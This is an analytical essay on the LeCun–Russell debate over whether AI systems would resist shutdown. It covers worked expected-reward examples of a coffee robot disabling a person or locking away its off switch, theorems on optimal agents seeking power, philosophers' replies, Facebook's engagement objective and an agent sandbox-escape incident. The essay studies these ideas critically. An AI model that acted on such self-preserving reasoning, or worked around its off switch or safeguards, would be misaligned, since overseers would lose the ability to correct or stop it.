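This observation is useful because designers could give machines tasks that end. It also distinguishes two examples that people often treat as the same. The Next Web described Russell's coffee robot as essentially Bostrom's paper-clip maker, but a machine whose goal is to get one cup of coffee can finish, while one whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible can't. A reader commenting on Pace's copy of the thread likened LeCun's point to existing research on "task-limited" AI, but thought all five of his ideas were much harder to carry out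 than they appear.

LeCun's point overlooks what the robot might do before it delivers the coffee. In a passage of *Human Compatible* that Conitzer quotes, Russell is writing about the time before the machine completes its mission, when it still has a reason to disable the switch. Delivering the coffee removes that reason, but it gives the robot no reason to undo any damage it has already done. If the robot has put Zador's force field around the switch, the force field will still be there. If it has disabled the person instead, there may be nobody left to turn it off.

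The longer a task takes, the more reason the robot has to prevent itself from being switched off. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance at every step that somebody turns it off. Over an errand of 10 steps, the total chance is about 1 percent, which is roughly the break-even point if pressing the button takes one step and the discount factor is 0.99. Over 100 steps, it is about 9.5 percent, and pressing the button is clearly worthwhile. Russell's other examples in the same passage are curing cancer, which might take decades, and calculating the digits of pi, which never end. He claims there that machines will act to preserve themselves given "more or less *any* definite objective", which is slightly more careful than the "any objective" of his magazine article.

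Many useful jobs are also open-ended. Olds's stock-market AI can always make more money, and the owner of a coffee robot would presumably want another cup the next day. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every cup, delivers one cup per step and discounts each later cup by 0.99, and suppose that once somebody switches it off it stays off. If nobody interferes, all its future cups together are worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. With a 0.5 percent chance of shutdown before each cup, they are worth only about 67:

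0.995 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.995) ≈ 67

If the robot spends one step disabling the person, it keeps 99 cups. At the same risk, the robot that had to fetch only one cup did better to leave the person alone. The break-even risk has dropped from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 because the robot now loses all its future deliveries if it is shut down. LeCun knew that open-ended objectives were different, but he argued that nobody sensible would give one to a superintelligent machine without safeguard terms. That argument is about what designers would do, not about the robot's incentives.

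A machine may keep acting even after it has finished a task with a clear end. Conitzer discusses an AI whose goal is to press a button that turns out not to shut it down. After pressing it, the AI might acquire resources to make certain it had done so, or press it many more times, "just to be sure". Similarly, a coffee robot that is 99.9 percent certain it has delivered the coffee could raise its expected reward very slightly by staying on to check, and its objective gives it no reason to stop. A deadline or a small penalty for continuing to act might solve this, but someone would have to think of including it.

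Russell made none of these replies in the thread, although his book already contained the main one. His next comment was the retort to Zador, and his later ones were mostly about the objectives people actually give machines and companies. He therefore left LeCun's first point unanswered, the only one of the five that dealt directly with the robot's reasons for protecting itself. The other four were about how people could restrain or defeat a dangerous machine.

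## How common and how strong are instrumental drives?

The coffee robot shows that a machine can have a reason to resist shutdown without a survival instinct, but not how many machines would have such a reason or how strong it would be. In the Facebook thread, Zador guessed that the scenarios in which killing all humans is a robot's best strategy are "close to a set of measure 0". LeCun wrote in the same thread that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives", and asked how else to explain why solitary animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate. Russell didn't directly answer either remark.

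### The orangutan argument

LeCun seems to reason that orangutans are clever and have goals that power would help them achieve. If instrumental drives were strong, orangutans would seek power even without an instinct for it. They don't, so the drives must be weak.

Alexander Turner quoted LeCun's remark in his review of the debate as an example of how confused the discussion had been. When a reader called it interesting and insightful and asked what was wrong with it, Turner admitted that it hadn't deserved such strong ridicule, but he still thought LeCun claimed too much. Turner agreed that orangutans show that some kinds of mind don't put much weight on gaining power, which is some evidence that machines needn't either. But he said an orangutan might behave differently if it were far more capable, or its kind of mind might be hard to reproduce in a machine. He added that on one reading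 LeCun's claim is true by definition, because an instrumental goal always serves some other goal.

Even on that reading, an instrumental goal can be nearly as strong as the goal it serves. People work for decades in jobs they dislike because they need the wages. LeCun himself relied on this later in the thread, when he said that laws control people by giving them subgoals such as "don't steal", which they adopt to avoid punishment. If such subgoals were always much weaker than built-in drives, laws would do little to restrain greed.

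Turner also offered LeCun a better argument. Some animals, such as humans, seem to have power-seeking drives, and others, such as orangutans, do not, so an agent can have some intelligence without seeking power. Engineers will try to build agents of that kind, so why expect the results to resemble humans more than orangutans? This version depends on what engineers are likely to produce, which was LeCun's main concern, rather than on any claim about weak drives.

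Another reader replied that even male orangutans fight, sometimes to the death, and took this as a sign that power-seeking is hard to eliminate. But the fights Zador and LeCun had described in their essay were over females. Mating is a built-in drive, so these fights are weak evidence about instrumental goals.

Orangutans may also have no empire because they would gain little from one. They live mostly alone and eat mainly fruit, and an orangutan that fought to rule others wouldn't get much more fruit by winning. How strongly an agent pursues power as a means depends on how much the power would help, what the agent would have to risk or give up to get it, and whether the agent can foresee any of this. Olds's stock-market AI could benefit from almost unlimited power, so the orangutan is a poor guide to what it would do.

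### How often is it optimal to stay on?

Turner's main complaint was that neither side realized it was arguing about a probability. They should have specified a particular world, said which objectives a machine might have and how likely each was, and then asked how often seeking power would be optimal. (Someone worried about what training produces would ask instead how often a machine learns to seek power.) Zador's "measure 0" comes closest to such an answer, but a set of cases has a measure only relative to a weighting of the cases, which Zador didn't give.

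In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to supply the missing mathematics. They cite the Scientific American essay and the Facebook thread as places where people had suggested that the worry comes from treating machines as human. The first version appeared in December 2019, too late for the dispute, and they published a later one in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

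They remove the rewards from a Markov decision process, leaving the states, the actions and where each action leads. Then they ask which actions are optimal for most possible reward functions.

Suppose a machine must choose between being switched off permanently and staying on, which lets it pick any of three other states and remain there. If the rewards for the four states are drawn independently from the same distribution, each state has a 1 in 4 chance of having the highest reward. Staying on is therefore optimal in three cases out of four, and if it left 99 states open, it would be optimal in 99 cases out of 100. Staying on is usually optimal because being off is only one of many possible states, even though nobody has given the machine a goal of surviving and it has no particular use for being on.

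The 2021 theorem applies to any reward function, not just random ones. It covers every way of reshuffling that function's rewards among the states. Suppose the futures open to the machine after one action include a copy of those open after another, with the states relabeled, and the machine can't reach those futures by some third route. Then at least as many of the reshuffled versions favor the first action as favor the second. For example, if an engineer gives a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, the machine does best to let itself be switched off. But the 1 could go in any of four states, and if it goes in any of the other three, the machine does best to stay on.

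Real environments rarely contain such neat copies, so Turner and colleagues also prove a more widely applicable result about machines that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. Temporary rewards don't affect that average, which depends only on where the machine ends up. In their example from the video game *Pac-Man*, going left gets the player killed at once and leads to a single "game over" screen, while the other directions keep thousands of possible endings within reach. Not going left is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score.

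This result requires that the machine value later rewards. A machine that valued only its next reward would have no general reason to keep its options open, because each possible next state is equally likely to be the best.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Roughly, the power of a state is the reward per step that an optimal agent starting there can expect to collect, averaged over the objectives it might have. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. Having a choice of three states it can stay in gives the agent a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

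Seeking power in this sense is not always optimal, as Turner and colleagues show with an example. One move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, but the first move is optimal in only a third of cases because it is a detour for most objectives. Similarly, a traveler can reach more places from a big railway junction than from a country station, but most people who live next to the country station have no reason to go to the junction first.

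### What resisting costs

In the example with four states, staying on is free. Zador's objection to Russell was that resisting people is dangerous, and the example can be changed to allow for this. Suppose the rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the machine succeeds in resisting shutdown with probability s, and if it fails it ends up with 0. Resisting is then worth s times the best of the three rewards. The chance that the reward for being off is lower than any given number between 0 and 1 is that number itself, and the best of three rewards averages 3/4, so

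share of objectives for which resisting is optimal = 3s/4

With a 10 percent chance of success, resisting shutdown is optimal for only 7.5 percent of objectives. The chance of success has to reach two thirds before resisting is optimal for half of them. Adding more states that the machine could reach by staying on doesn't raise this share much, because the share can never exceed the chance of success.

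This supports Zador to some extent, since the threat of retaliation can make resistance rare. But resistance remains optimal for some objectives unless it is certain to fail, and the share of such objectives rises as machines become harder to stop. A fixed loss of reward also makes resistance less common. If the machine is sure to succeed but must give up a quarter of the maximum reward to resist, resisting is optimal for about half of all objectives instead of three quarters. The exact figures depend on assuming, for convenience, that rewards are spread evenly.

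None of this settles Zador's guess about genocide. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they write that they don't yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. The theorems do count against the broader claim that a machine would need an unusual objective to have any reason to stay switched on.

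### From optimal policies to trained machines

Turner and colleagues say their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. The theorems cover only optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, where the agent can see everything relevant. Real machines rarely find the optimal policy or see everything. DeepMind's gridworld experiments showed that two programs with the same rewards and the same off switch can learn to behave differently.

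The theorems also count every reshuffling of the rewards equally, although some objectives are much more likely than others to end up in a machine. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They add that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which is close to what LeCun had been saying. They answer that a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find, but the theorems don't show how hard.

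Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, told Turner that it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all. He argued that the optimal policy for a human would be the arrangement of neurons best suited to reproducing. People with that arrangement would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, he said, and we learn nothing from this about how people actually behave. Turner replied that physicists also begin with simplified models, and that one should understand the simple case before adding complications.

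In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli then dropped the assumption of optimality, which made the theory much more general. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing an adjustable setting can switch its choice from one outcome to another. The procedure doesn't have to be intelligent. One of their examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so five of its six settings lead to B. A "stubborn" procedure that chooses A at every setting is not retargetable, so their result doesn't apply to it. A designer would want a machine that is stubborn in this sense about accepting shutdown, whatever other goals people give it.

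Turner later came to think that Ngo had been right, and he called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less useful. He changed his mind mainly because he no longer believed that training a machine with rewards generally produces a machine whose goal is reward. In the usual methods, the reward controls how strongly training reinforces the machine's recent actions, and the machine may end up with quite different goals or with none that are easy to describe. Turner and colleagues added a footnote to a later version of their paper, warning that reward functions only sometimes describe a trained agent's goals. They give chess with a reward for winning as an example where the reward function roughly does.

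In a memo on his website, Turner went further and described himself as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers on them. To show how counting can mislead, the memo describes a neural network that researchers trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits, out of 100 million possible ones. An astronomically large number of rules fit all 992 answers, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to the remaining problems. Such networks still learn to add, although anyone who only counted rules would expect them to fail on new problems. Training strongly favors some rules over others. It may likewise favor some goals over others, so the fact that most possible goals reward staying on isn't good evidence that a trained machine will have one of them.

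Turner didn't withdraw the theorems. He still thinks they offer some insight into machines that have their own goals and plan to achieve them, and he still worries about people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects. Russell assumes that his coffee robot plans toward a goal, so Turner's retreat doesn't affect that example, but it does make the example harder to extend to machines that companies train.

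### Philosophers on what counts as power

Philosophers have since approached the question with decision theory, which doesn't depend on how a machine was trained. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent with randomly selected desires and asks what rationality alone would lead it to do. He finds a bias toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias toward acquiring resources, and he thinks the biases he does find support predictions of catastrophe only weakly at best.

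Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He treats an agent's situation as a set of *lotteries* to choose from, each a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. He then imagines an agent with unknown goals. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it prefers, that no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

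Suppose one situation offers such an agent all the lotteries available in another, plus some more. Tarsney proves that the agent is then more likely than not to choose the larger set, counting ties as coin flips. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent could do better whatever it wanted, the agent will almost certainly choose it. More money or computing power might come close to extending the agent's options in this way.

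Survival fits this pattern well. A destroyed machine has no further influence, so it has only one lottery. A surviving machine could presumably get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can also choose others.

Gallow had objected that one can define power so that it is trivially useful, for instance as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost. Tarsney grants that his first results are elementary, but replies that they have a consequence for behavior. If a more powerful position is better for an agent, the agent will accept a small enough risk to reach it. This bears on LeCun's question about strength, but leaves open how small the risk has to be.

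Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can then always predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first option, because it can rule the disaster out. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. Neither option simply offers more power, so predicting the agent's choice requires knowing something about what it wants.

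Tarsney's results are more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost at will. An agent with nearly any goal would find such power attractive, unless seeking it had large drawbacks or the agent could already expect to do well without it. The general argument is much less predictive in a world with many strong agents, where even the strongest has no realistic chance of gaining such power and trying to gain it is dangerous.

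Zador was describing a world like this, and Russell one in which people could no longer stop the machine, so both could be right.

Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can have the power to get its way only if the others lack the power to stop it. An off switch is a clear example, because either the person can stop the machine or the machine can keep running regardless.

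### Would a machine go as far as catastrophe?

Staying on, or wanting more money, is a long way from overthrowing humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people move too quickly from one to the other. He distinguishes three claims that often go under the name of instrumental convergence:

- power would help agents achieve many different goals
- many agents are likely to pursue power
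- many agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity

Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. This example supports LeCun's claim that instrumental drives are weak better than the orangutan example does, because it shows how an agent can see that something would be useful and still not pursue it very far. But a coffee robot that values only coffee would have no other values to hold it back.

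He had criticized the power-seeking theorems in an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, to which Tarsney was partly responding. His first objection in the 2026 paper is that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown, and that power in Turner's sense is just a better position to achieve one's goals. An agent might want that position to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. He also cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people could reduce a machine's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

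In his second objection, Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the machine can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. In the four-state example, splitting "off" into five kinds of sheep-counting would put five of the eight final states in Dreamland, so going there would be optimal in 62.5 percent of cases.

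If this prediction is right, engineers have an easy way to get rid of dangerous machines. But an intelligent machine might see that all the sheep-counting is much the same and value it accordingly. In that case the prediction is wrong, and counting states isn't a reliable way to predict what machines will do. Thorstad finds this second possibility more plausible, and it seems to be. Tarsney's argument about survival, however, doesn't rely on counting states, only on the assumption that a running machine could do nothing if that best suited its goals. Dreamland is therefore a serious problem for using Turner's theorem to forecast what machines will do, but a much smaller one for the idea behind the theorem.

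Finally, Thorstad questions why it matters what a machine would do if its values were reshuffled. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, and other swaps would lead him to other crimes, but this doesn't mean he came close to being a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. He argues that a machine with reasonably good training likewise needn't have been lucky to end up with harmless values. Turner reached much the same view of counting arguments on technical grounds. The analogy holds only if training shapes a machine's values roughly as Thorstad's upbringing shaped his, though, and Russell worried that people don't know how to ensure this.

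*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid having to say how goals are distributed. Against Gallow's point that random desires produce only biases, it argues that a possible human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. But it concedes that we can't predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. Russell's "however small" has the same weakness. When the chance of shutdown is tiny, so is the coffee robot's gain from disabling the person, and a robot whose objective gave the person's welfare even slightly more weight than that gain would not disable them.

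## Would competent designers give a machine a dangerous objective?

Giving the person's welfare some weight is a simple example of what LeCun called a safeguard term, a part of the objective that penalizes harmful behavior. His main argument on Facebook was that any competent designer would include such terms. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent and very powerful machine an open-ended objective without them. He compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

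The argument that competent designers would not give a machine a dangerous objective assumes that they will want safeguards and know how to write them. LeCun thought safeguards would be easy to write because "simple terms in the objective" would prevent the behavior Russell described.

Adding a safeguard term to a machine's objective is harder than the comparison with brakes suggests. A brake stops a car whatever the reason for stopping, so its designer needn't foresee the child in the road or the fallen tree. A safeguard term discourages only the behavior it describes. The coffee robot's off switch is the closest thing it has to a brake, but the robot, unlike a car, has an objective that disabling the switch can help it achieve.

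LeCun himself cited early jetliners that lost wings and early cars without seat belts as examples of the mistakes people make with every new technology and then fix. But the engineers who left out seat belts weren't stupid, so competent designers can evidently leave out a safeguard that later seems obvious.

Francesca Rossi made LeCun's point more gently. She agreed that it would be easy to build a coffee machine that ignored human values, but asked why anyone would. She wrote that it would be odd to build a robot that could kill people or prevent its own shutdown without also giving it priorities that put a life above coffee.

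Richard Mallah, who worked on AI safety at the Future of Life Institute, replied to her that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective. Even a designer with perfect intentions would have this problem. He also wrote that people have strong social and economic reasons to make money from AI before it is safe enough. A designer who knew exactly which caveats to add might still give in to these pressures.

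### Adding a safeguard to the coffee robot

The coffee robot shows what Mallah meant by caveats. Suppose again that coffee is worth 1 and there is a 2 percent chance that the person switches the robot off on the way. Now add a penalty of 0.05 for harming the person, and give the robot another option, locking the door to the room with the off switch.

| What the robot does | Expected reward without the penalty | Expected reward with the penalty |
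|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person and the switch alone | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Disables the person | 1 | 0.95 |
| Locks the door to the off switch | 1 | 1 |

LeCun is right about the behavior in Russell's example. Adding one simple penalty term to the robot's objective stops it from disabling the person, and the penalty only has to be larger than the chance of shutdown. But the robot's best option is then to lock the door, because the penalty doesn't apply to that.

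The designers could penalize locking doors too, but the robot might then hide the key, cut the wire to the switch or send the person on an errand. To prevent interference this way, the designers would have to penalize every method the robot could find.

A better safeguard would penalize the robot whenever it lowers its chance of being switched off, whatever method it uses. Nobody in the thread suggested this, though it would have been LeCun's best reply. But making good coffee also lowers that chance, so the designers would have to specify which ways of avoiding shutdown are acceptable. This brings back the problem of spelling out what people want.

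Making the penalties enormous doesn't solve the problem either. If every delivery carries a 1 in 500 chance of accidentally scalding somebody and the penalty for harm is 1,000, the average penalty is 2 per delivery, twice the reward for bringing the coffee, so the robot will do nothing. Zador had the same difficulty in 2024 when he tried to find weights for Asimov's laws.

The example counts against LeCun's word "simple", and this objection gets stronger as machines become better than their designers at thinking of options. It doesn't show that real designers would forget about the door, or that a locked door would be a catastrophe. Designers would presumably watch the robot in a test kitchen and fix any problems they saw.

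### "All the time"

Rossi asked why we would build machines that don't share our values. Russell replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time." He blamed the standard model and gave three examples: social media systems that maximize clicks, photo-labeling software that minimizes its total error, and fossil-fuel companies that maximize profit. He credited the fossil-fuel example to the inventor Danny Hillis.

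In 2015 Google's photo software labeled pictures of Black software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend as gorillas. Software trained to make as few errors as possible treats that mistake as no worse than confusing two breeds of dog. Nobody at Google wanted this result, and it didn't take malice or unusual carelessness to produce it. The developers had used an ordinary objective that didn't account for how much worse some errors are than others.

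This answers Rossi's question about intentions well. It answers LeCun less well, because a photo labeler can insult people but can't take over anything, and its designers had less reason to be careful than the designers of a superintelligent machine would. LeCun supplied the kind of example Russell needed, in which the machine had real power.

### Clicks, time and "meaningful social interactions"

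LeCun offered Facebook, his employer, as evidence that people can change an objective when problems appear. He wrote that the company had stopped maximizing clickthroughs several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favored posts shared by friends, he wrote.

Russell replied that this "makes my point for me". He said Facebook changed the objective because it was the wrong one. He wrote that the platform is "not super-smart but it is super-powerful" because so many people spend so much of their day on it, yet the company had given it a bad objective.

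Russell's "QED" is premature. LeCun had said that only a fool would give a bad objective to a *superintelligent* machine, and people take more care over an airliner than over a bicycle. But Russell did show that a bad objective can look sensible when somebody chooses it, which LeCun's talk of stupidity leaves out. Clicks, for example, are a reasonable first guess at what people want to read. LeCun later called the Facebook story "unremarkable", because people take measures to correct bad side effects when they emerge. It is unclear how long that will keep working as machines become more capable.

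The public record supports LeCun's account of the change. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018) reported on 11 January 2018 that the company was starting to favor posts from friends and family over those from publishers and brands. Mosseri's *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018) described the aim as more connection with people and less solitary consumption of media. Facebook also accepted a drop in use. Nieman Lab quoted Zuckerberg as saying that changes to the service had reduced the time people spent on it by about 50 million hours a day, which Fortune (2018) put at roughly 5 percent.

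Neither LeCun nor Russell discussed how well the new objective was working. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, described the objective in detail. Facebook scored posts by the "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, that they produced. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. Facebook multiplied these points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

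On these figures, four people arguing under a post count for more than a hundred people who like it. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in the fall of 2018 that the most divisive material was spreading best. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook counted every one as significant, the comments were worth 480,000 likes.

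Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter, but Facebook's own researchers were finding much the same. According to an internal report from April 2019, a Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led the party to increase its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new algorithm rewarded heavily.

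When LeCun cited the change in September 2019 as an example of a company correcting its objective, some of his colleagues had been warning for months that the new objective was doing harm. The warnings became public two years later. LeCun worked on AI research and did not run the News Feed, so he may not have known about them.

The new measure also did some good. According to one internal memo, users found posts from people close to them more meaningful and more trustworthy. A Facebook spokesman told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is a fair point, since the memos are much better evidence of what Facebook knew than of how much anger the formula added to politics.

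Both of Mallah's replies to Rossi apply to this case. The formula had no term for hostility, so an insult could score as high as a kind word. James Barnes, a former employee, said that Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform had become too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire. Facebook was under commercial pressure from the start, because users had been commenting and sharing less and it wanted to reverse the decline. That pressure also limited the repairs. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the weight on predicted reshares for health and civic posts, after early tests showed that this helped limit false content. When employees proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but according to an internal memo, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

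Facebook thus had some means of restraining its ranking software and chose to apply it to only part of the system. But the software never did anything to protect its objective. The resistance came from people who valued what the objective measured. The case supports Russell's view that capable people can easily choose a bad objective, but it is not evidence about whether a machine would defend one.

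LeCun has since accused other AI companies of the kind of incompetence he found hard to imagine in 2019. In Forlini's (2026) interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he discussed an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, but the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed", and such incidents were "totally preventable". He may well be right, and nobody claims that those agents were superintelligent. But his 2019 argument depended on designers taking the precautions available to them, and by his own account a leading company had failed to do so.

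Bengio had already asked in the thread how anyone could guarantee that no single person would act stupidly or, more likely, out of greed for power, even if good designers knew how to make AI safe. LeCun was considering what a sensible engineer would do, but if the technology spreads, safety also depends on what the least sensible engineer does.

### Do existential threats have to be designed?

In the comment where he brought up Facebook, LeCun also disagreed that there was a high risk of building an existential threat by accident. He said existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

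Russell answered with climate change, which nobody designed and which he said many people consider an existential or near-existential threat. People created the corporation, "a fixed-objective maximizer", for other purposes, and fossil-fuel corporations became extremely powerful. By his account, they foresaw global warming five decades earlier and planned a campaign that "outwitted the rest of the human race". He wrote that they lost the academic argument but won in the real world. He connected this to externalities, the economic term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction. In his terms, these are things that an objective leaves out and a system damages while pursuing it.

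If climate change threatens humanity's existence, LeCun's statement is false as worded. Many scientists would call climate change extremely dangerous but not existential, and if they are right, the example doesn't strictly refute him. It still shows that activities people undertake for ordinary reasons can create an enormous danger.

It is harder to say whether a corporation is a fair stand-in for a machine. The two are alike in some ways. A company can pursue profit at the expense of things its accounts omit, achieve its goals better than any individual could, and lobby against laws that would restrain it. The lobbying is instrumental, since the company does it to protect its profits rather than for its own sake.

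But a corporation doesn't really maximize one fixed quantity. Its managers also care about their salaries, their reputations and sometimes the public, and its employees can resign or leak documents, as Frances Haugen did at Facebook. Oil executives knew roughly what they were doing when they misled people about the climate, so the harm wasn't accidental in the way that harm from Russell's coffee robot would be. The companies also didn't cause climate change alone, since billions of customers wanted the fuel, and state-owned producers in countries without much of a profit motive burned and sold plenty of it.

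Some of these differences make the machine look worse; a coffee robot, for example, has no employees with a conscience. Others favor LeCun, who argued that machines will be much easier to control than organizations because people can alter their objectives directly. The fossil-fuel example is therefore good evidence that grave threats can arise without a designer who intends them, but it is little help in estimating how likely a machine is to become such a threat.

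LeCun did not answer the example. He could not easily have rejected the comparison altogether, because he had already used it himself. He had described corporations and governments as "super-human and super-intelligent entities" whose values people keep aligned through law. He had also said that this occasionally fails, and that such failures are "a considerably more immediate existential threat than AI". This contradicts his claim about explicit design, unless he thought that people design those failures on purpose. In another comment he more carefully described the disagreement as being about the *risk* of inadvertently producing a dangerous system whose objective nobody can modify. That version allows for accidents and is easier to defend.

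### Guardrails inside the objective

LeCun later worked out what the safeguards might look like, but he already had the idea in 2019. That August, when asked about HAL on the *Yann LeCun* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called it an example of value misalignment, in which people give a machine an objective without constraints such as not killing anyone. This is closer to Russell's view than the description of HAL in the Scientific American essay a month later.

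He calls his proposal "objective-driven AI". In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, described a machine that chooses its actions in four steps:

1. It estimates the present state of the world.
2. It imagines a sequence of actions and uses a *world model*, a learned simulator, to predict what they would lead to.
3. It scores the predicted outcome with a task objective, which measures how far the outcome is from the goal, and with guardrail objectives, which penalize dangerous states anywhere along the way.
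4. It searches for the sequence with the lowest total and acts on it.

In symbols, the machine looks for the actions that minimize

T(final state) + G(state 1) + G(state 2) + … + G(final state)

where T is the task score and G the guardrail score. People write the guardrails, and the machine can't change them. LeCun says that they can make such systems "safe by construction". Today's chatbots learn to behave well from examples and may behave differently in an unfamiliar situation, whereas this machine would check every plan against its guardrails before acting.

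LeCun's proposal is a clear advance on "simple terms in the objective", but it also makes the machine more like the one Russell was worried about. Russell's argument applies best to a machine that plans, predicts the effects of its actions and pursues a goal people fixed in advance. Unlike a photo labeler, which does none of these things, LeCun's machine would do all three. If it predicted that shutdown would leave the coffee undelivered, its task score would favor plans that avoid shutdown, and only the guardrails could rule those plans out.

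In a post quoted by TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun named submission to humans and empathy as the two main guardrails he has in mind, along with many simpler rules. The Decoder quoted two of the simpler ones, which forbid running people over and swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Engineers can probably write rules like these, though even simple rules require a machine to recognize people reliably. Submission to humans is much harder to write down. If designers could define it well enough for a machine to score its plans by it, they would have solved most of Russell's problem, since a submissive robot wouldn't resist human control.

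Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows how to do this. He was criticizing LeCun's 2022 paper, which described an earlier version of the design. In that version, the machine's basic drives are in a module called the intrinsic cost, which measures the machine's "discomfort". LeCun suggests some benevolent drives, such as taking pleasure in human joy, but also pain, hunger (for a robot, a low battery), curiosity and "instinctive fears".

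In 2015 LeCun told the BBC that there was no reason to build robots with drives like ours. Seven years later, however, he proposed building in several of them so that a robot would avoid wrecking itself or running out of power. Byrnes points out that a machine with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to make sure people can't refuse to recharge it.

To see whether the kind drives would outweigh the others, Byrnes guessed how an engineer might build them. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether the humans nearby are joyful, in pain or praising the robot. The engineer would train a neural network to imitate the ratings, then freeze it and install it in the machine. Byrnes imagined a machine that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin while they deliriously thank it, a scene that might get nearly perfect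 scores.

Byrnes doesn't claim that the machine would necessarily do this, and LeCun might have had a different method in mind. The problem isn't limited to the heroin example, because the frozen network is reliable only for scenes similar to the ones people rated. A machine that searches thousands of plans for the best score will tend to find unusual ones that the network misjudges. A reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, defends the architecture but suggests changes to it.

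In his Harvard slides, LeCun lists learning the cost modules and planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve, and says that people will solve alignment through trial and error and tests in sandboxes. In 2019 he thought it "rather incompetent" not to provide a way of adding new terms to the objective, but in his 2022 paper he says that the intrinsic cost must not be open to learning "nor to external modifications", so that it can't drift toward bad behavior. Other parts of the design remain adjustable, including a trainable critic that predicts future discomfort, but a mistake in the fixed part would be hard to repair.

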